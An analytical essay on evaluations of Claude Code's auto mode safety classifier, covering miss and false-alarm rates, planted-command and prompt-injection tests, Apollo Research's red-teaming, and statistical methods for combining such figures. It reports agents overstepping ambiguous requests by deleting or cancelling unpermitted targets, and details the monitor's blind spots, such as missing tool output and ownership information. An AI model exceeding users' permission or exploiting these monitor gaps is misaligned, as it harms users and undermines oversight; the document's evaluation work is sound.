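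The review has two stages. In the first, the classifier gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material in a second stage and reasons before deciding. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

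The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removed the tool output because attackers can hide instructions in it. As a result, the classifier lacks some facts. For example, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

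### The eight results

| Setting | Sample | Unit | Judge | Version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee traffic, March | 10,000 tool calls | Harmless action | Not published | Classifier on Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% false positives |
| Curated real actions, March | 52 dangerous actions | Dangerous action | Employees and later reviewers | Same | 17% missed |
| Generated data leaks, March | 1,000 attempts | Dangerous action | Dangerous by design | Same | 5.7% missed |
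| Ambiguous tasks, April | 253 actions, 142 of them unsafe | Unsafe action | Claude Opus, using a list of permitted targets | April 2026, with Sonnet 4.6 as the agent | 81.0% missed, or 70.3% of those the classifier reviewed |
| Tester study, August | 1,053 planted commands | Dangerous command | Dangerous by design | Not published | 11% missed by auto mode, 86.4% by testers |
| Apollo Research's attacks, August | Number not published | Attack | Dangerous by design | Before and after changes to the classifier | 12% missed before, 7% after |
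| Flagged sessions, August | Number not published | Session | A model | Versions in use in May and June | Serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of auto mode sessions, 6.3% of manually approved ones |
| Prompt injection, August | 72 scenarios, ten runs each | Attempt | Whether the attack succeeded | Claude Code 2.1.205 | 0 of 720 succeeded |

Only five of the eight figures are miss rates. The 0.4% is a false positive rate, the 2.4% is the share of sessions that contained harm, and the zero is an attack success rate for the agent and its safeguards together.

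### Obvious danger and doubtful consent

Anthropic published the March results for each stage of the classifier, which shows what the second stage gains and loses.

| | Harmless employee actions blocked | Curated dangerous actions missed | Generated data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In 10,000 harmless actions, the second stage would remove about 810 of the first stage's 850 false alarms. But it also approves some dangerous actions that the first stage flagged. The first stage missed 18 of the 1,000 data leaks, and the second let through another 39.

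The 17% corresponds to nine of the 52 curated actions. The first stage's 6.6% would be 3.4 actions, which isn't a whole number. The figure may be an average over several runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain it.

Anthropic also used the 52 actions during development to tune the first stage and to compare designs that showed the classifier more or less of the session. The 17% figure could therefore be somewhat too low for new actions of the same kind.

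The gap between 17% for the curated actions and 5.7% for the data leaks is unlikely to be due to chance, because their 95% intervals (about 9% to 29% and about 4.4% to 7.3%) don't overlap. The more likely cause is the kind of danger involved. Sending a password to an unknown website is dangerous in almost any session, while overwriting a project's shared history may be what the user wanted or a serious mistake, depending on what the user agreed to.

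In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite history. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as consent. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

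The 0.4% false positive rate is much more precise, with an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%, but it covers only the work of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic also doesn't state whether the 10,000 tool calls in the denominator include those that skip the classifier. If half of them skipped it, the false positive rate among reviewed actions would be 0.8%.

At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May have included at least one block, according to Anthropic's August post. This figure counts sessions rather than actions and includes correct blocks, so it can't be compared directly with a false positive rate per action. With a false positive rate of 0.4% and independent errors, a session with 26 reviewed actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

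### Deliberately ambiguous requests

The 81% comes from AmPermBench, which Ji and colleagues built to test how auto mode handles requests with a clear purpose but unclear limits. Its 128 prompts cover four maintenance jobs: deleting old branches of code, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services, and deleting stored files. Within each job, the prompts vary in how specific the request is, how many targets it might cover, and how much damage a mistake could do.

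One prompt asks the agent to cancel the user's "stale job for ticket 4812". Ji and colleagues listed the permitted targets for each prompt based on the ticket number, the owner and the part of the system involved. They counted an action as unsafe if it touched anything else. The agent worked in isolated containers with imitations of the real command-line tools, so nothing it deleted was real.

Across these sessions, the agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unsafe. Auto mode allowed 115 of the unsafe actions, which gives the 81.0%. But 51 of those 115 were file edits that the classifier never reviewed. It reviewed the other 91 unsafe actions and missed 64 of them, or 70.3%. The unreviewed edits therefore account for about 11 of the 64 percentage points between 17% and 81%, and the remaining 53 must come from other differences between the two tests.

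The test environment made file edits unusually common. When the agent couldn't find the command-line tool it expected, it often edited a local file that listed the jobs or the stored objects. In many real companies, changing such a list wouldn't delete anything from cloud storage. But such edits are dangerous in projects whose files control live systems. Ji and colleagues give configuration management and data pipelines as examples.

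The overall rate also depends on the case mix, because one job supplied more than half of the unsafe actions.

| Job | Unsafe actions | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting stored files | 84 | 78 | 92.9% |
| Deleting branches | 22 | 17 | 77.3% |
| Restarting services | 4 | 3 | 75.0% |
| Cancelling jobs | 32 | 17 | 53.1% |

Without the stored files, the miss rate would be 37 of 58, or 64%. That is still far above 17%, so this one job doesn't explain the gap.

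A more important cause is that Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, often with nearly identical names. To tell them apart, the classifier would need information about who owns each job or branch, which is usually in the tool output it doesn't receive. Auto mode missed 94% of unsafe actions when the request named a single target and 78% when it covered a wide range. Ji and colleagues suggest that large batches look suspicious to the classifier while a command aimed at one wrong target looks routine, although the pattern was weaker within individual jobs.

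The false positive rate was also much higher than in Anthropic's test. The classifier blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it reviewed, or 31.9%, compared with 0.4% of employees' harmless actions. Many of the blocked actions were legitimate restarts of production services. The agent often responded by retrying the restarts one at a time, and each further block counted as another false positive.

A miss rate of 81% also doesn't mean that 81% of the tasks ended in harm. When Ji and colleagues ran the same prompts with the permission checks off, the agent completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely, compared with 42 with auto mode on. The improvement is small and, with one run per prompt, could be due to chance.

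Claude Opus assigned the labels, and a person who checked 50 of them agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues report that reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%. But at that rate of disagreement, a person would dispute about 30 of the labels for all 253 actions. Even if all 30 were misses that a person would have called safe, the miss rate would be 76%, still far above 17%.

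A later benchmark, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), extends the idea to 69 families of tasks and 2,208 prompts. It reports on agents that run without any confirmation, so its results show how often agents overstep unclear instructions, not how often auto mode stops them.

### Planted commands and human reviewers

For the tester study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment made for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

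Anthropic also ran auto mode on the same commands. It published the totals and the number of disagreements in each direction, which are enough to calculate the other two counts.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode missed 116 commands (11.0%), and the testers missed 910 (86.4%). Where the two disagreed, auto mode made the safer decision 800 times and the tester six times. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference this large.

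It is less clear how well the 86.4% describes developers at work. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. A developer might look more closely at a command aimed at the company's live database. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The testers' miss rate also depended on when the vendor planted the command. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, so their miss rate would have been about 95% if the vendor had planted every command that late. Auto mode's miss rate did not change with session length.

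These results concern people clicking through a long series of requests. In its March post, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. There is some evidence that users pay more attention to larger decisions, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Part of that difference may reflect how often users want a different plan.

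Anthropic doesn't give a false positive rate for either side of the study. The 0.4% rate from March makes it unlikely that auto mode blocked nearly everything, but that figure comes from different work and probably from a different version.

The number of distinct commands is also unreported. If every command was different, the 95% interval for auto mode's miss rate would be about 9% to 13%. If the vendor used only 20 commands and showed each to about 50 testers, missing the same two commands every time would give auto mode a miss rate of roughly 10%. In that case, another thousand testers would improve the estimate of human attention but add little information about the classifier.

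The difference between this 11% and the 17% on curated actions could be due to chance, because the curated sample has only 52 actions. If the difference is real, the planted commands were probably easier to catch. The vendor swapped in a command that was clearly dangerous and didn't follow from the tester's request. The 52 curated actions came from an agent that was trying to help, so the session could easily contain something that looked like consent.

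### Apollo Research's attacks

Of these results, only the fall from 12% to 7% compares two versions of the classifier on the same attacks. Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Its three data sets covered broad failures, data theft and threats related to safety.

Apollo Research shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic and advised it on how to stop them. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Apollo Research tested the new version on the attacks it had shared and on a second set that Anthropic never saw.

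The published 12% and 7% combine both sets, so they partly measure how well Anthropic fixed attacks it already knew about. For the unseen set, Anthropic reports only that the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, it would have missed 120 out of 1,000 and caught 880. The new version would then miss about 60 of the 120 and 18 of the 880, or about 7.8% of the total.

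That is close to the combined 7%. It supports Anthropic's claim that the changes help against new attacks, but only for attacks that weren't adapted to the new version.

Anthropic doesn't report how many attacks there were or whether the new version blocked more harmless actions in exchange for fewer misses. The March false positive rate of 0.4% was measured on an earlier version, so it can't be paired with the 7%.

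According to Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), the pilot's goal was to develop a method for red-teaming such monitors and establish good practices. It wasn't designed to estimate how often auto mode fails in general. Anthropic warns that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and warns against taking 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

The miss rate was 17% in March and 7% in August, but the cases changed along with the classifier, so misses may have fallen but these two figures can't establish it. Running the August version on the 52 curated actions would give a fair comparison, but Anthropic's August post doesn't include that result.

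### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for how severe the harm was and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 means damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

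Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

A session can avoid harm because the classifier blocked a dangerous action or because the agent never attempted one, so the 2.4% isn't comparable to miss rates such as the 17% or the 11%.

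The two percentages also don't show how common serious harm is in each mode, because the model graded only sessions that the safety systems had flagged. Suppose users ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged all 63 sessions in each group that contained serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 sessions in total with manual approval and 2,625 with auto mode, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Auto mode would look much safer even though harm was equally common. The systems might flag more auto mode sessions if, for example, each blocked action counted as a warning sign.

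Even with a random sample of sessions, the modes would be hard to compare because users chose which one to use. Someone working on a live database might approve each step, while someone fixing a small bug might turn on auto mode. Manual approval would then have the higher rate of serious harm because people used it for riskier work. Session length could instead raise the rate for auto mode, because the agent works for longer and each session has more chances to go wrong.

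The judge also had a harder decision to make about manually approved sessions than about auto mode sessions, because the user may have clicked "approve" on the harmful action itself. The 6.3% figure could change depending on whether that click counts as asking for the action. This question seldom arises in auto mode.

Anthropic credits auto mode with preventing harmful actions in its heading for the result, and press coverage repeated the causal interpretation. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports that manual approval was more than twice as likely to result in unrequested harm. The data support only the narrower claim that serious harm made up a larger share of flagged sessions with manual approval than with auto mode. To find out whether auto mode caused the difference, Anthropic would have to assign the mode at random to users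 willing to work in either.

### No successes in 720 injection attempts

The eighth result comes from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to test indirect prompt injection. Outside a test, its 72 scenarios would end in irreversible harm such as stolen data or financial fraud. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and did not show Anthropic the scenarios beforehand.

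| System | Permission checks | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models | Auto mode | 0% |
| Three Claude models | Switched off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex | Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Full access | 19.03% |

The 720 attempts appear to be per model, since 5.83% is 42 of 720 and 19.03% is 137 of 720. Pooling the three Claude models therefore gives 2,160 attempts, which lowers the upper bound from about 0.4% to about 0.14% if attempts are independent. Pooling barely lowers the more cautious bound of about 4%, because all three models faced the same 72 scenarios.

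With the checks off, an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded, or about two in 2,160, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. Even if auto mode had no effect, there would be a 14% chance of seeing no successes with it on, assuming the attempts were independent. That chance could be higher if both successes came from the same scenario.

Far more attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol without a guard, and OpenAI's Auto-review cut the number from 137 to 42, a fall of 69%. This doesn't show that Auto-review is the better guard, because a guard's effect is easier to measure when attacks on the model often succeed. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out, so the 5.83% figure may be out of date.

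The attacks were also a fixed set that Trajectory Labs had optimised against the older Claude Opus 4.7, so none of the tested models faced attacks developed specifically for it. The agents reached the web through a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, without the safeguards in either company's own browser extension.

Some weeks before Anthropic published the results, its employee Cat Wu told an audience that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", according to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison. Finding no successful attacks in 72 scenarios isn't enough to support such a broad claim. A researcher later reported a successful attack on auto mode outside those scenarios. That single report doesn't contradict the earlier result, which covers only the attacks Trajectory Labs tried, and it doesn't provide a new success rate.

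### How the figures get quoted

People who quote these figures leave out some of the detail behind them. Ji and colleagues describe both the 0.4% and the 17% as rates on production traffic. That is roughly right for the 0.4%, although the traffic came only from Anthropic's staff. The 17% comes from a curated set and is subject to partial verification bias. They do say that their own 81% reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure.

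Later papers can omit that qualification. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) correctly describe the 17% as a result on a curated set of 52 actions, then report that further external testing found a miss rate "as high as 81%". They mention that 36.8% of actions fell outside the classifier's scope, but not that Ji and colleagues deliberately made the requests ambiguous.

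Tu and Tu cite the figures to argue that permission checks aren't enough and that developers should also train agents to use less authority. Either figure supports that argument. But "as high as" makes 17% and 81% look like two ends of one range, as if outsiders had repeated Anthropic's test and found a much worse result. A reader could even take the midpoint, 49%, as a reasonable estimate of how often auto mode fails, although no one has measured that miss rate on any set of cases.

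Both figures also describe the auto mode of early 2026. When Trajectory Labs ran its test in July, Claude Code had reached version 2.1.205, and Anthropic had changed what the classifier sees. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 made auto mode the built-in starting mode on every plan. Many of the users who now get it by default do different work from Anthropic's employees, and none of the eight results measures the miss rate in their sessions.

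## Combining figures from several settings

A company whose developers use auto mode may want to know how many dangerous actions the classifier will miss in their ordinary work. No published result measures this, but the company can combine several results into an estimate. That estimate depends heavily on which kinds of danger the company assumes are common, and nobody has measured how common each kind is.

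### From separate rates to one estimate

The following procedure is for ordinary use, where nobody is deliberately trying to get past the classifier.

1. Name the target quantity, including the system, its version, the users, the period and what counts as a failure.
2. Put all the figures in one unit, and leave out any that don't convert.
3. Correct each figure for the judge's errors, if evaluators have measured them.
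4. Divide the cases into classes that don't overlap and that have different failure rates.
5. Take each class's rate from the setting that measures that class best.
6. Multiply each rate by the class's share of real traffic, and add the results.
7. Carry the uncertainty in the rates and the shares through to the total.

Suppose the target quantity for auto mode is the number of dangerous calls (actions the agent attempts) that the classifier misses in every million calls it reviews. This rules out the 81%, which includes file edits that the classifier never sees, and the 2.4%, which counts sessions. Three usable rates remain. Anthropic measured 17% on overeager actions, in which the agent oversteps while trying to help, and 5.7% on data leaks. Ji and colleagues measured 70.3% on the ambiguous actions that the classifier reviewed.

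None of the three figures is corrected for judge error, because nobody has published the error rates that a correction would need. This may matter little for the 70.3% figure, because the six labels that a human checker disputed all concerned file edits, most of which the classifier doesn't review.

Suppose that 100 of the million reviewed calls are dangerous. The table uses two invented ways of dividing them between the classes.

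| Class | Miss rate | Calls, first split | Missed | Calls, second split | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overeager | 17% | 60 | 10.20 | 85 | 14.45 |
| Data leaks | 5.7% | 20 | 1.14 | 10 | 0.57 |
| Ambiguous | 70.3% | 20 | 14.06 | 5 | 3.52 |
| Total | | 100 | about 25 | 100 | 18 or 19 |

The miss rates are the same in both splits, so the difference comes only from the assumed shares. The classifier would miss about six of the 100 calls if all were data leaks, and about 70 if all were ambiguous.

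The classes also need a clear boundary. Some of Anthropic's 52 overeager actions may also have been ambiguous, in which case the 17% already includes part of the third class. Someone with access to the 52 actions could sort them and recalculate the rate.

The other 999,900 calls are harmless. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, the classifier would block about 4,000 of them. Adding the 25 misses gives about 4,025 wrong decisions in a million, an overall error rate of 0.4%. This rate doesn't show how many dangerous calls the classifier missed, because it would round to 0.4% whether the classifier missed all 100 or none.

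The number of false alarms also depends on the mix of cases. In Ji and colleagues' test, the classifier blocked 31.9% of the safe actions it reviewed. If 1% of harmless calls were like those actions, false alarms would rise from about 4,000 to about 7,100.

To carry the sampling error through, let *Nᵢ* be the number of dangerous calls in class *i*, *mᵢ* the measured miss rate and *nᵢ* the number of cases behind it. If the cases are independent, the variance of the total is the sum over the classes of

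*Nᵢ*² × *mᵢ*(1 − *mᵢ*) / *nᵢ*

This gives a 95% interval of about 19 to 32 misses under the first split and about 10 to 27 under the second. Under the first split, 91% of the variance comes from the 52 overeager actions. Quadrupling that set would cut the margin of error from 6.4 misses to 3.6, while testing more data leaks would hardly change it. Neither interval includes uncertainty about the split.

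### Estimating the shares

Stating an assumed traffic split doesn't show that real traffic follows it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes this point about open-ended use of language models, where users' next inputs depend on the model's replies, the interface and their own choices.

A company that estimates the mix of dangerous calls from those the classifier blocked would undercount the classes it often misses. Under the first split, the classifier would block about 50 overeager calls, 19 data leaks and 6 ambiguous calls. Ambiguous calls are 20% of the dangerous ones but only 8% of those blocked. Using the blocked calls as weights would give a miss rate of 18% instead of 25%.

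The company can correct for this by dividing the number of blocked calls in each class by the share of that class the classifier catches. For ambiguous calls, that is 6 divided by 0.297, or about 20 dangerous calls. When the classifier catches only a small share, a small error in that share changes the estimate a lot. If it caught 20% of ambiguous calls instead of 29.7%, the estimate would be 30.

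A random sample avoids this problem but takes far more work. Reviewers would have to read about 500,000 calls to find 50 dangerous ones, compared with about 4,075 to check every blocked call in a million. If the company estimated the shares from those 50 dangerous calls, the margin of error on the miss rate would be about 9 percentage points, counting the errors in both the shares and the class rates. But it could simply count how many of the 50 the classifier missed, which would give a margin of about 12 points and need no outside figures. Reweighting is therefore most useful when the shares can be estimated with little work.

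The weights for combining figures are easier to determine for some benchmarks. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrites test questions in different writing styles and discards rewrites that change the meaning. It discards more rewrites of hard questions, which leaves too many easy ones. To correct for this, it calculates a score for each difficulty level and weights that score by the level's share of the original questions, which is known exactly. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same weighted sum for a language model's failure rate and allows the judge's error rates to differ between classes.

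### Transportability

A rate is transportable if it is the same in another setting as in the one where evaluators measured it. Reweighting allows the shares of the classes to change between settings but assumes that the miss rate within each class is transportable. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) makes this assumption, called covariate shift, when it converts test results into scores weighted for deployment.

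The assumption can fail even for a well-made test. Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025), in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, use a simple model of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. In the model, a person develops the disease if they have the variant or some alternative cause, and also a further cause that every case requires. Let *t* be the share of people with the variant and *v* the share with an alternative cause. The variant's sensitivity, the share of future patients who carry it, is

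*t* / [*t* + (1 − *t*)*v*]

Sensitivity is 69% when *t* is 25% and *v* is 15%, and 68% in a second population where *t* is 30% and *v* is 20%. The rate carries over well because both causes became more common together. If *t* had stayed at 25% while *v* doubled to 30%, sensitivity would have fallen to 53%, because testing for the variant misses people who get the disease without it. Similarly, auto mode's classifier usually has no information about who owns a job or a branch, so it will miss a larger share of dangerous calls in settings where the danger more often depends on ownership.

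Precision carried over worse in the same example. Among people with the variant, 30% develop the disease in the first population and 40% in the second. Sadatsafavi and colleagues show that carrying over sensitivity and specificity and adjusting for the higher prevalence gives a prediction of 42.9%, which is much closer to 40% than the original 30% is.

For auto mode, the assumption is doubtful in all three classes. The 17% was measured on overeager actions that somebody noticed, which may be easier to catch than the rest. The 5.7% was measured on leaks that Anthropic generated, many of them deliberately obfuscated in ways that an agent leaking data by accident wouldn't use. The 70.3% is an average over different tasks. Ji and colleagues' counts imply that the classifier missed 15 of the 30 unsafe job cancellations it reviewed, but 29 of 35 unsafe deletions of stored files. At those rates,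 it would miss 10 of the 20 ambiguous calls in the first split if all were cancellations, and 16 or 17 if all were file deletions.

Dividing the cases into narrower classes helps, but leaves fewer cases in each class. Another approach is to test how much the result would change if the assumption were false. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) points out that data from the original setting can't confirm the assumption, and replaces it with a parameter for how much the settings might differ. If the odds of a miss in the company's sessions could be anywhere from half to twice the odds in the tests, the estimate for the first split would range from 17 to 36 misses, instead of being 25.

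If evaluators also have data on the cases in the new setting, they can correct for some of the differences. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) does this for people's ratings of AI output, adjusting for a different mix of cases and for how raters ended up in the sample. Neither adjustment can account for unrecorded differences.

Two sound results can't always be combined. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that the end of one inference has to match the start of the next in five respects: the object tested, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period. For example, a study of a model's answers to legal questions doesn't support a claim about memos that lawyers have reviewed, unless something connects the two. A company that uses the current version of auto mode needs newer measurements or evidence that the March and April rates still hold.

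### Averages and pooled counts

Averaging the three miss rates gives 31%. This is also a weighted estimate, and it assumes that each class makes up a third of dangerous calls only because there are three published figures. If Anthropic had published a second test of data leaks with the same result as the first, the average would fall to about 25%.

Pooling the counts gives nine misses on overeager actions, 57 on data leaks and 64 on ambiguous actions, or 130 of 1,143 cases. That is 11%, less than half the estimate from the first split. The pooled rate is so low because 87% of the cases are data leaks, which are easy to generate. With 10,000 generated leaks instead of 1,000, it would be about 6%, although the classifier would be no better.

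Pooling counts can make an improved classifier look worse. For example, a new version could have a lower miss rate than the old one in each class but a higher pooled miss rate, because evaluators tested it mostly on the harder class.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaks missed | 54 of 900 (6%) | 3 of 100 (3%) |
| Ambiguous actions missed | 70 of 100 (70%) | 450 of 900 (50%) |
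| Pooled | 124 of 1,000 (12%) | 453 of 1,000 (45%) |

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Pooling is safe when the samples estimate the same quantity, such as two random samples of the same traffic under the same version. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a study of programs that detect grievances in text, applies that rule. Its researchers labelled three groups of sentences: a random sample, some that a word list flagged and some that it didn't. They make claims about the whole population only from the random sample or from reweighted samples.

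### Joint meta-analysis of both error rates

Medical researchers often combine several studies of one diagnostic test. The usual method, the bivariate model, takes the two-by-two table from each study and converts sensitivity and specificity to log-odds, which for a proportion p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The model assumes that these pairs of log-odds vary between studies according to a joint normal distribution.

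This model estimates a typical sensitivity and specificity, how much each varies between studies, and how they vary together. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, strongly recommends this model or a closely related one, according to *Neuropsychological Measures that Predict Progression from Mild Cognitive Impairment*.

Miss rates and false positive rates should be combined as pairs because both depend on the classifier's threshold. Suppose one evaluator uses a low threshold and finds a miss rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 10%, while another uses a high threshold and finds 20% and 1%. Averaging each rate separately gives 12.5% and 5.5%. But if the trade-off between the two rates is a straight line on the log-odds scale, some threshold would give about 10.3% and 3.2%. Averaging the rates separately would therefore make the classifier look worse than it is.

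Results often differ by more than chance would explain. *Assessing variability in results in systematic reviews of diagnostic studies* calls this statistical heterogeneity and notes that it is harder to assess when each study supplies two correlated rates. When heterogeneity is large, the typical sensitivity may not describe any particular hospital or any one company's traffic. The model also doesn't use the shares of cases in the setting the reader cares about, so it can't replace reweighting.

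The bivariate model has five parameters, which makes it unreliable with few studies or few failures. *Performance of methods for meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy with few studies* examines this problem. The shortage of studies rules out the model for auto mode, because only Ji and colleagues measured both error rates on the same set of tasks. Anthropic's 0.4% and 17% come from separate samples, so they don't form a pair.

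The method suits AI systems that have been studied more. For example, *Imaging Biomarkers of Glioblastoma Treatment Response* used it to combine studies of machine-learning classifiers that assess how brain tumours respond to treatment. Those studies tested different classifiers, so the combined result describes a type of system rather than any one classifier.

### Bayesian synthesis with a bias term for each source

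Bayesian methods can include a judgement about how far each source is likely to be from the target quantity. The inputs are each source's counts, a prior distribution for the true rate and another for each source's bias. A prior describes what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. On the log-odds scale,

rate in source *j* = true rate + bias of source *j*

The output is a posterior distribution, which shows how plausible each value of the true rate is, given the data and the priors.

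For example, we might want to estimate how often auto mode misses overeager actions in customers' sessions. The evidence includes Anthropic's curated set, in which the classifier missed nine of 52 actions, and the Anthropic tester study, in which it missed 116 of 1,053 planted commands. The calculation below initially treats all values of the true rate as equally likely and uses a normal approximation.

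| Assumption about bias | Estimated miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source is biased | 11% | 10% to 13% |
| Each source may be biased in either direction | 13% | 7% to 25% |
| The same, but planted commands are probably easier to catch | 17% | 9% to 31% |

In the second row, each bias has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a source's odds of a miss could easily be 2.7 times too high or too low. The third row also assumes that the planted commands lower the log-odds by 0.5 on average.

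Without bias terms, the tester study largely determines the combined estimate because it is 20 times as large, and the interval is too narrow to be believable. Adding bias terms makes the difference in size matter much less. The counts can't be used to tell which row of the table is right, because they measure how much two sources disagree but not which is closer to the truth. A poor prior can therefore produce a narrow interval around the wrong value, so analysts should publish the results under several priors, as in the table.

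A developer with records from earlier releases can estimate the bias instead of assuming it. Williams and colleagues did something similar with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which overrepresent difficult cases. For each kind of failure, they fitted a straight line, on logarithmic scales, relating earlier models' scores on these prompts to the rates later observed in real use, and used it to predict the rate for GPT-5.4. Simulated conversations gave better predictions than this method in six of nine categories. A fitted line is reliable only if the new model's test scores relate to its behaviour in use in the same way as the old models' scores did.

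Another Bayesian method, latent-class analysis, treats the true label of each case as unknown and estimates it from several imperfect tests. *Comparative accuracy of typhoid diagnostic tools* applies it to typhoid tests. Evaluators could use it when they have several AI judges and no reliable labels, but the estimates can be badly wrong if the judges tend to make the same mistakes and the analysis assumes their errors are independent.

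### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a rare failure by making it more common and then correcting for the change. For a language model, the inputs are a prompt, a judge, the model under test and a second version of the model that fails more often. Evaluators draw *k* answers from the second version. If *p* is the probability that the tested model would write a given answer and *q* is the probability for the second version, then

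estimated failure rate = the sum of *p*/*q* over all harmful answers, divided by *k*

Suppose the tested model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the second version once in ten. A sample of 1,000 answers from the second version will contain about 100 harmful ones. The weights of those harmful answers average 1/1,000, so they add up to 0.1, and dividing by the 1,000 answers sampled gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. A sample of the same size from the tested model would probably contain no harmful answers.

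In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used this method on five open models and 313 harmful requests. They created the second version of each model by altering its internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. They also tried blending this version's word choices with the original model's, which keeps every answer possible. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

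The same tests show why rare failures matter. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer for 74% of the requests.

The main danger is a kind of failure that the tested model produces but the second version almost never does. Suppose such a kind makes up half the tested model's failures, and occurs once in 20,000 of its answers but once in a million of the second version's. A sample of 1,000 answers from the second version will nearly always contain no such failure, and the estimate will then be half the true rate. If one does appear, its weight of 50 will raise the estimate to about 5%, roughly 500 times the true rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and looks for second versions that make every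 kind of failure more likely by a similar factor.

Comparing two estimates from the same sample can reveal problems. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses an amplified model's failures to extrapolate to the original model, assuming that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line. It also reweights the same failures by importance sampling as a check. Agreement between the two estimates is reassuring but not conclusive, because neither uses examples of a failure that the amplified model never produced.

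The result applies to one prompt at a time. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so estimating the rate in ordinary use still requires a representative sample of prompts. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling the prompts unevenly too. Evaluators would find more of the rare failures by choosing riskier conversations, and could then correct for the uneven sampling, as Pinterest does with its weighted samples of views.

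Evaluators can't reweight red-team results in this way, because nobody knows how likely a red-teamer or an ordinary user is to write a particular prompt.

### Combining layers

Many systems have more than one safeguard. If two classifiers each miss 10% of harmful actions and either can block an action alone, it is tempting to multiply the rates and conclude that only 1% get past both. This is correct only if their errors are independent. If they miss exactly the same actions, 10% get past both. In general,

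share missed by both = first miss rate × second miss rate among the actions the first one missed

Errors often coincide because some actions are hard for any classifier. Suppose two classifiers each miss 1% of easy actions and 91% of hard ones, and one action in ten is hard. Each misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent among easy actions and among hard ones, 8.3% of all actions get past both, and nearly all of those are hard. Evaluators should therefore multiply the two miss rates separately for easy and hard actions, then average the results, weighted by each group's share of all actions.

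The effect of a second layer also depends on whether either layer can block an action alone or both must agree. The table assumes that each classifier misses 10% of harmful actions and blocks 1% of harmless ones.

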